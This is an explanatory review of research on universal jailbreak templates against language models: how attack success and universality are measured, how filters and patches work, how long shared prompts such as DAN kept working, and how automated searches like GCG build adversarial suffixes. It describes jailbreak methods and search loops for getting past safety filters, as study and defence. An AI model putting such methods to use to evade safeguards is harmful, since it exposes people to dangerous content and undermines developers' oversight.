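# Automated search for universal jailbreak templates and what it means for AI safety filters

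## Jailbreak templates and the filters meant to stop them

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests in everyday language, but their developers train them to refuse some, such as requests for working malware or instructions for a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the measures meant to stop harmful answers. Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and researchers have since written programs that search for them.

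Many jailbreaks are made by rewording one question until the model answers it, and the attacker has to start over for the next question. A jailbreak template is a fixed text with a slot for any harmful request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses P for the prompt an attacker wants answered and P′ for the modified prompt the attacker submits. In this notation, a template is a rule that turns any P into a P′, so the attacker doesn't have to reword each request.

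A jailbreak is universal if it works for most requests in an area of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to a one-off toxic reply. The difference matters to him because the harmful projects he worries about take many exchanges with a model. A trick that unlocks one answer out of fifty isn't enough to complete such a project.

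### The layers a request meets

When a user submits a filled-in template to a commercial chatbot, an input filter usually checks the text first. This filter is a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that compared such classifiers in partnership with NVIDIA, describes their one job as deciding whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. If the input filter allows the text, it goes to the main model, which the developer has safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer. The developer can later search the records for accounts with a pattern of violations and act against them.

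Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for its model Claude Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that each is imperfect alone and relies on combining them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply.

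The boundaries between layers can be weak points. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic later replaced them with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

To work on a commercial product, a template has to get past the input filter, make the model answer, and get that answer past the output filter, preferably without the attacker losing their account. Much academic work tests only whether the model answers, using models that researchers download and run without filters. Success rates from these tests are good evidence about the model's safety training, but weak evidence about whether a template would work on a commercial product.

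### Universality as a number

Take a set D of harmful requests from one area and a template T. The universality of T can then be written as a fraction:

U(T) = (requests in D for which the filled template yields a harmful and usable answer) ÷ (all requests in D)

This is a special case of the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A person or another model judges which answers are harmful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), for example, used 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

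The two numbers differ when an attack can use more than one text, so a paper can truthfully report a 100% attack success rate without having a universal template. Wei and colleagues computed the success rate of an attacker who could pick among 28 different attacks for each request. It was 100% on their first set of 32 requests, for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. No single template matched that, and the best reached 94% on GPT-4.

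The mathematics doesn't determine how high U(T) must be for a template to count as universal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, requires a template to work on all eight of its target queries, with each answer about as detailed as an undefended model's. FAR.AI, a research organisation, set its threshold at three quarters, so a template that works on seven of eight queries would be universal by its standard but not by Anthropic's. The Anthropic researchers report that no attack got all eight in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses), which leaves open how many got six or seven. Anthropic's own later proposal for rating the severity of jailbreaks treats breadth as a graded scale instead of using a cut-off, which seems more informative.

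A template's score also depends on which requests are in D. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, ask for bomb-making instructions. A template that works for bombs therefore raises its score by nearly five percentage points for what is really one success.

Then there is the word "usable". The cheapest way to score an attack is to count the answers that are not refusals. Wei and colleagues did something slightly stricter, counting answers that were on topic, and said openly that they did not grade quality or accuracy. Souly and colleagues showed how much can hide in that gap. They tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and found the full answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own scoring rule is

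score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Say a template draws non-refusals on eight requests out of ten, but three of the eight answers are fully specific and convincing and the other five are empty. A refusal count gives 80%. The usefulness score averages 30%.

Differences of that size occur in practice. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared automatic judges with them. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, while their own rule was off by 0.01. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, looked for the reason in the jailbreaks themselves. Few people can check whether a bomb recipe is correct, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, chiefly in mathematics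 and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys, so a jailbreak that lowers accuracy from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. Some attacks had almost no tax and others had a tax of up to 92%, even when they got past refusal about equally often. The worst losses came from attacks that use a second model to rewrite the prompt. A template that leaves the request in its slot unchanged would probably reduce accuracy less, unless it also demands an awkward encoding.

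The jailbreak tax varies too much to correct old success rates by a fixed amount, so the practical option is to judge the answers again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* did this in June 2026 for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It ran four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent success judged a second time, independently of the first verdict.

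### Transfer to new requests, other models and later versions

A search tests a jailbreak template on particular requests, against a particular model, at a particular time. The template transfers if it also works on other requests, on other models, or at later times, and it can fail on any one of these alone.

Researchers can test whether an attack works on new requests by holding some requests back while they design it. Wei and colleagues designed their attacks with the 32 requests already mentioned, then ran the top three on 317 held-out requests that they did not look at until they had collected the data.

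| Template | GPT-4, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 held-out | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| Second combination | 69% | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| Role-play template from a sharing site | 75% | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Success rates were higher on the held-out requests in four of the six comparisons, still zero in one and one percentage point lower in the other. But GPT-4 wrote those 317 requests, so they may be more alike, and easier, than what a determined attacker would ask.

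Transfer to other models is much less dependable, as the bottom row shows. The role-play template worked even better on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% of the 32 requests) but never worked on Claude v1.3. The combinations, by contrast, failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because that model could not follow such complicated instructions. A template can thus fail because the developer trained the model against that kind of attack or because the model is too weak to understand it, and only the first reflects well on the defence. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports similar variation across 39 text models that the consortium tested with one suite of attacks. Safety scores fell by 19.81 percentage points on average, but the effect of each tactic differed widely between models.

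Developers change models and filters without changing the product name, so results for one version may not hold for later ones. For this reason, Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within six days. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of an automated suffix attack (a search for a string to append to the request) worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against OpenAI's later GPT-4o, and suggested that developers may have trained newer models against such strings. This is at best weak evidence about versions, because GPT-4o is a different model, not an update of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A clean test would run the same template against the same product on successive dates.

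### Why one template serves many requests

A template does not mention a specific topic such as bombs or malware, so it must exploit a weakness in refusal generally. Wei and colleagues proposed two such weaknesses.

Wei and colleagues call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A template can contain harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer which, if the model follows them, make a refusal an unlikely continuation. This conflict doesn't depend on which request fills the template's slot. To check that the instructions were responsible, Wei and colleagues changed them and kept the rest of the prompt. With GPT-4, a prompt that dictated the opening of the answer succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests, but on only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. Rules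 that excluded the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, and on none when the rules were reversed. Because the first comparison is only seven successes against two, it is better evidence that the instructions help than of how much they help.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more from pretraining on general text than safety training covers, so it may learn to read an encoding or an unusual format without having seen any refusals in it. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in a common text encoding and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the less capable model, complied with 3% and mostly gave unclear replies because it could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters too, because a classifier cannot flag harmful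 content in an encoding it cannot read.

Both ideas have remained useful for classifying attacks, though they are hard to prove for commercial models whose training is secret. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model resists individually, provide evidence of mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the classification according to the kinds of language that each training stage covers, but still presents it as a hypothesis.

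A model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first few. They measured how far the predictions of models with and without safety training differ at each token of a harmful answer, and found the difference concentrated at the start. On the 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

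This would explain why some templates are universal. If the same few opening words of a response determine whether the model refuses, whatever the subject, then a template that changes those words works for every subject. It also gives a search program a simple target, since the program can look for any text that makes an agreeable opening likely, without judging the harmful answer that follows.

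Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason for the concentration. Training changes a model most where it predicts badly. Once a refusal has begun, even an untrained model predicts the rest of it well, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. Formally, if the model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction at that position (which governs how much training can change it) is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant that bounds how quickly the model's raw scores change. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C. But they treat probabilities around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and with ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules out nothing. Lyu and colleagues fairly call their measurements a soft analogue of the assumption. The theorem makes the mechanism plausible but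 doesn't show how strong it is. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already traced the pattern to a learning signal that weakens at later positions.

Lyu and colleagues also correct the earlier account. They found that a model can switch to a harmful answer well after a long, proper refusal, so protecting the opening is not enough. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states indicate harmfulness more clearly as a harmful answer grows longer, although the signal appears mainly at special markers that the researchers insert and much less in the words of the answer. This suggests that ordinary safety training makes poor use of information the model already has. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly concludes that the evidence is consistent with shallow safety training in selected models but does not show that safety as a whole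 is a filter added at the end.

Safety training can also be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and it often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and found that this suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 by 2.7 times as much as standard training, averaged over three models. Even so, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow and proposes its own remedy. Most of the direct measurements come from small models with public weights, and it is unknown how far they hold for the largest commercial models.

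### What a filter costs harmless users

If safety training leaves gaps, a developer can put a strict filter around the model. But almost all chatbot users are harmless, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that it blocks) of 0.5% would block 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

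- Harmful requests stopped: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless requests stopped: 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

The filter blocks more than 500 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Checking every blocked request by hand, at a minute each, would take over 800 hours of work a day. Reviewers therefore have good reason to look for accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly, and Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations before acting against an account.

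If a stricter filter caught 99 harmful requests but doubled the false positive rate to 1%, the service would stop four more harmful requests and block 50,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four requests were for, and it might be if one was for a pathogen recipe. A better classifier would block fewer harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, which would mean about 5,000 refusals a day at this service.

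Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives by setting its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter unlocks only low-risk requests, but also that programmers and security staff get refusals when doing ordinary work.

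Another limitation of the 95% figure is that it is an average over some collection of harmful requests. For an attacker with a working template, the catch rate may be close to zero, because the template exploits the same gap on every request. Measuring that rate requires adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence.

### What a patch can mean

When a developer announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the patch may be any of three quite different things.

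The quickest defense is a blocklist, to which the developer adds the template's text or a distinctive part of it. It rarely blocks harmless users, and it stops people who copy the template from a website. It does little against someone with a search program, who can generate a variant that is not on the list.

Retraining a filter takes more work. The developer gives the classifier examples of the new jailbreak, ideally with many variations, so that it learns the pattern rather than the exact words. The main model doesn't change. After a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new techniques. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

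Retraining changes the model's own refusals, and it is the only one of these patches that stays in place when people download a model and run it without filters. Those people can still train the refusals away. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The patch lasts longer on a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, but it may block only some kinds of attack. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. Every role-play template they tried on it failed, and the model refused even a harmless request inside those templates. Their second combination of techniques still worked on 84% of harmful requests.

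## How long jailbreak prompts shared online kept working

Online posts that share jailbreaks are dated, so they give some idea of how long a template keeps working once it is public. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected a year of these posts for *Do Anything Now*, named after "DAN", a widely copied prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules.

The collection draws on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three websites for sharing prompts and two public datasets. From December 2022 to December 2023, these sources yielded 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers relied mostly on users' own tags to identify them. As a check, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Most posters were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak,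 79% did so only once, though 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later went through the collected jailbreak prompts again and discarded many as role-play stories written for one purpose rather than templates.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Users copy and edit one another's prompts, so Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar text. They tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, then put every question into every prompt five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question, so a general description of a botnet did not count when the question was how to build one. They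 used ChatGLM, one of the six models tested, to judge the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 90% of 400 answers.

The prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average on GPT-3.5, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average overstates their effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions when asked directly. It answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and slightly fewer (89.6%) with one. Questions about illegal activity are a better test, because GPT-3.5 answered only 5.3% of them without a jailbreak, compared with 51.7% with an average one and 100% with the best.

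The researchers also added three safety filters of the time to GPT-3.5, which lowered the jailbreak prompts' average success rate by only 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points. The first filter, OpenAI's moderation service, cut the most effective prompt's success rate by 43.1 points, but the rate remained above 50%.

### How long they circulated

Families of fewer than nine prompts circulated for 42 days on average, and typically two accounts spread them across two sources. Larger families circulated for 208 days, spread by 24 accounts across seven sources. The earliest of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days.

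Each family's span runs from the first post of any variant to the last, so a family can last 208 days without any single text staying popular that long. Some of the spans are also too short, because the collection stopped in December 2023 and new posts from two of the 11 large families were still appearing in the middle of that month. The starting dates are uncertain too. One family took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and its users had asked one another not to share it publicly, to avoid detection. A prompt like that may be in use for months before its first public post.

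Shen and colleagues' tests only weakly support their suggestion that the large families lasted longer because they worked better. A random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded 64.4% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 68.5% for the large families, and 16 of the sampled prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time. A family with many posts will also tend to cover a longer period just because it has more dates.

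### Staying online and still working

A post can stay up after its prompt stops working, or be removed while the prompt still works. In December 2025, Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum (PiunikaWeb, 2025), which was one of the 14 sources. The ban was unrelated to whether OpenAI had fixed any of the prompts.

The only way to find out whether an old prompt still works is to run it again. Shen and colleagues did this on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023:

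| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts' success rates stayed almost the same between March and June, but most of the prompts failed on the November version. Of the 55 prompts from large families, 39 fell below a 10% success rate.

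The November average of 10.3% is far below the 41.6% for questions without a jailbreak, so by then an attacker did better on average by asking directly. The researchers also put harmless questions, such as a sum, into prompts that had stopped working. The model refused those as well, so it seems to have been reacting to the template rather than the request inside it. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard, which could be a blocklist, a retrained filter or a retrained model. The protection was brittle, since rewording the prompts automatically raised the best success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and it usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's previous score. Three prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

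The date a jailbreak prompt was last posted is a poor guide to when it stopped working, and can be too early or too late. The original DAN family first appeared on 8 January 2023 and last appeared on 11 October, nearly four weeks before the date of the November version of GPT-3.5. Another large family had stopped appearing by 7 May, although the average prompt worked about as well on the June version as on the March one. Five of the 11 large families were still being posted after 6 November, when most of the tested prompts no longer worked on the newest GPT-3.5, though some of those posts may have been aimed at other models.

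It is also useful to separate how long prompt injections stay online from whether they work. Prompt injections are instructions that someone plants on a web page for an AI system to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a 2026 measurement study, looks for each injection in archived copies of the page from three, six and twelve months earlier, and separately tests whether injections have any effect. They worked in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% on closed commercial ones, so an injection could stay online for a year and hardly ever work.

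### How a detector ages

A filter trained on older jailbreak prompts may miss newer ones. To measure how quickly this happens, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next one on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% (plus or minus about two percentage points) to 0.3%. Retraining with human labels for every prompt gave the same reduction. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of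 them harmful, retraining would catch about four more harmful requests each day. The detector would block about 10,000 harmless requests a day with or without retraining.

In the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining if the first detector was good. But when the first detector was trained on only one week of human-labelled examples, retraining it monthly on its own labels barely helped. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% with no retraining and 0.2% with human labels.

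A real filter might do worse, since about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took old vote counts from JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks, and drew ten prompts for each day. They chose half by total votes, to imitate novices, and half by how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users. The 3,000 simulated examples use only 76 templates, so a detector retrained each week had usually seen the current week's templates already, paired with other requests.

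It is also unclear how much of the simulated material was new. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, but the vote counts run to December. If both are right, some of the later change came from old prompts gaining or losing votes. The experiment also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, whereas a serious attacker would learn about it and adapt.

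The retrained detector did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers tested it on templates from two automated search methods that were absent from their data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that drew harmful answers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar weakness in LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of those using three kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data.

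For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that ignores what a jailbreak looks like. Once the model has given a harmful answer, the detector removes the request from the prompt and tries ten other harmful requests in its place. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt. This roughly measures how universal the jailbreak is. The second detector caught 51% and 79% of the automated attacks that the first mostly missed. It was less accurate on the ordinary prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the successful jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. The researchers therefore see it as a way to alert human analysts, who could add newly found jailbreaks to the training data.

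A developer also has to notice that the attacks have changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when a detector's readings stay unusual for several prompts in a row. In one test, it went off in 47% of the streams that switched to an unfamiliar source of attacks, so it missed about half of the changes it was meant to find. It raised a false alarm in only 3.5% of the streams that switched between familiar sources.

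### What this implies about patch speed

Judging by the average results of the GPT-3.5 tests, a jailbreak prompt from 8 January 2023 would still have worked after 156 days, on the 13 June version, but would have failed after 302 days, on the 6 November version. The tests don't show when between those dates the change came, or whether OpenAI was responding to particular posts. The dates are also those of model versions, and OpenAI could have changed a filter on the ChatGPT website at any time without changing the version.

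Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content*, a newsletter article from the period of "DAN 5.0", reported that people on Reddit suspected OpenAI staff were watching the forum and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top. The March and June results don't support the idea that the model itself was patched that quickly. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave Fortune (2023) a more cautious prediction that April, saying that some jailbreaks would stop working as models changed and that people would find new ones.

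How fast a developer can respond depends on what it has to change. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, while a separate classifier can be updated far more often. Their weekly update schedule shows what is feasible, not what any company did. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial filter that went through six rounds of updates, each triggered when the system confirmed a new kind of jailbreak or harmful content in live traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead searches for newly published jailbreaks on a fixed schedule, such as weekly or monthly. Other researchers have tried retraining a filter from a single example.

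The number that matters most to users and attackers is the time from a jailbreak's first successful use to a working fix, and none of these schedules gives it. Someone outside the company needs both dates to calculate it. Developers rarely publish the date of the fix (Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 is an exception), and the date of first use can also be hidden, as with the Discord families.

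### Shared prompts in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have more data on how often jailbreaks succeed than on how long they last. *PrompTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from online communities and found success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. The models, questions and scoring all differ from those of 2023, so the fall from 68.5% does not measure progress. Still, a gap that large suggests that by 2025 most prompts copied from a forum failed on current commercial models. Davies mentions an exception, a model that his team broke in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew.

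*JailMeter* (2026) offers a fairer comparison over time because it runs the same 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and scores them all the same way. The attacks are generally less successful on newer models, most clearly within one model family. But these methods come from research papers, and some write a new prompt for each request, so the result is weak evidence of how long a fixed template keeps working.

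*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks on current systems raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. This rise is smaller than the nearly 20 points in MLCommons' earlier test, but the benchmark's developers warn against reading the difference as progress because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judges. Three systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. These models may have learned to recognise common attack formats, though an attack that garbles the request would also reduce unsafe answers.

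*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) offers the most optimistic reading. It examined real conversations over time and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' strategies hardly changed, while toxic answers became less common. Toxic language is a rough proxy for harm, because a model can explain something dangerous politely. The paper concludes that defences are improving faster than attacks because human ingenuity has limits. Those limits may not apply to a program that searches for templates, and the paper suggests that academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks.

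## The first universal suffix and the automated searches after it

Until the summer of 2023, people wrote most working jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then described Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that finds templates automatically. Each template leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a fixed suffix of about 20 tokens, which often reads like gibberish. The program searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, whatever the request.

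Zou and colleagues started with open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For each model, the program used 25 harmful requests to build one suffix, which the researchers tested on 100 new requests. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers, the suffix worked on 100% of the original requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it worked on 88% and 84%. AutoPrompt, an older and very similar program, reached only 35% on the new requests for Llama-2, so a small improvement in the search made a large difference.

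The researchers couldn't inspect the commercial models, so they built suffixes on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, and tried them on the commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
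| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success if any of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row has the highest figures, but there the attacker could try several texts on each request. The paper's body text gives slightly different figures for this row, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. If a universal template has to work for most requests, the joined suffix is the only text in the table that qualifies, and only on GPT-3.5, where it reached 79.6%. No single text reached 40% on any other commercial model.

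The PaLM 2 figures also overstate how often a single answer was harmful, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers per request and counted a success if any was harmful. If each answer had a 5% chance of being harmful, the success rate over eight answers would be 34%, close to the 36.1% in the table.

Zou and colleagues thought the suffixes might have transferred well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on that model's answers. That would make the result less alarming for developers whose models aren't closely related to any open model. The researchers also noticed what looked like an input filter in Claude's chat interface, but doubted it would help for long, because attackers had defeated every similar detector for images.

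### Disclosure and the published strings

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. But Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about jailbreaks, tried a published string on ChatGPT on 27 July 2023, the day the research became public, and it still worked.

In The New York Times that day, Metz (2023) reported that anyone could now get nearly unlimited harmful information out of any leading chatbot. This overstated the findings for Claude 2, which resisted about 98% of the requests even when the attacker could try every suffix. TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* reported that OpenAI and Google had told Wired they were looking into the findings and still working on their models' weaknesses.

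A blocklist can stop a published string, but it can't stop the program that found it from searching for others. Zou and colleagues said it was unclear whether or how developers could adequately address the underlying problem.

### The search loop

Most automated searches for jailbreaks run in a loop. The program proposes candidate templates, tests them on sample requests, scores the answers and starts the next round from the best candidates. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe human attackers as following the same loop of trying something, looking at the result and adjusting.

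The methods differ mainly in the feedback they need:

- Methods that use a model's internals estimate from its calculations which changes would help, so they can attack a commercial model only through transfer from an open one.
- Methods that read full answers have a second language model look at what went wrong and write the next attempt.
- Methods that need only a pass or fail make variations of whatever has worked best so far.

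An attacker with less feedback usually needs more attempts. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on five open models. A method that reads full answers averaged 16 to 22 answers per success, while one that relies on pass-or-fail results averaged 180 to 304. These averages exclude requests on which a method never succeeded, so they understate the total effort.

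Developers therefore have a reason not to tell users exactly why a filter blocked a request. Extra attempts also cost the attacker money and give the developer more chances to notice the account. FAR.AI has tried to estimate the monetary cost.

### Why held-out requests matter

A program that tests many candidates will find some that look universal by luck. Suppose a template really works on 50% of requests, and the program accepts any template that works on at least 8 of 10 test requests. The template's chance of passing is

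P(at least 8 of 10) = (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to succeed on exactly eight, nine and ten requests. If the program tries 1,000 such templates, about 55 will pass. There is even a 62% chance that at least one will work on all ten requests, if the templates succeed or fail independently of one another.

Templates that pass by luck can outnumber the good ones. If five of the 1,000 candidates worked on 90% of requests and the other 995 worked on 50%, about 59 would pass the test, and fewer than five of those would come from the 90% group.

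Testing the winning templates on held-out requests removes most of those that won by luck. Only about three of the 55 would succeed on at least eight of ten new requests. With 100 new requests, a template that really works half the time has less than a one in a billion chance of succeeding on at least 80. But if the researchers repeat the search until a template passes the held-out test, those requests become part of the search and no longer protect against luck.

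The calculation assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently. If several of the ten ask for much the same thing, as the 24 bomb requests in AdvBench do, they tend to succeed or fail together, and more templates pass by luck than calculated.

In Zou and colleagues' tests on the open models, success fell by only two and four percentage points on held-out requests, so luck explains little of that result. However, they found signs that their program was fitting the suffix too closely to particular models. The suffix's score on Vicuna and Guanaco improved during the search and then levelled off, but its success on other models rose only during the first half and then started to fall. To detect this, the researchers needed models that the search had not used, as well as new requests.

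A search can also exploit errors in the scoring. If an automated judge sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the search will keep the templates that produce those mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges were vulnerable to this and checked their own successes by hand.

### Perplexity filtering

The 2023 suffixes were easy to spot because they didn't look like ordinary writing. A filter can detect this by calculating a text's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines the perplexity of a text of n tokens as

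perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it, and the sum covers all n tokens.

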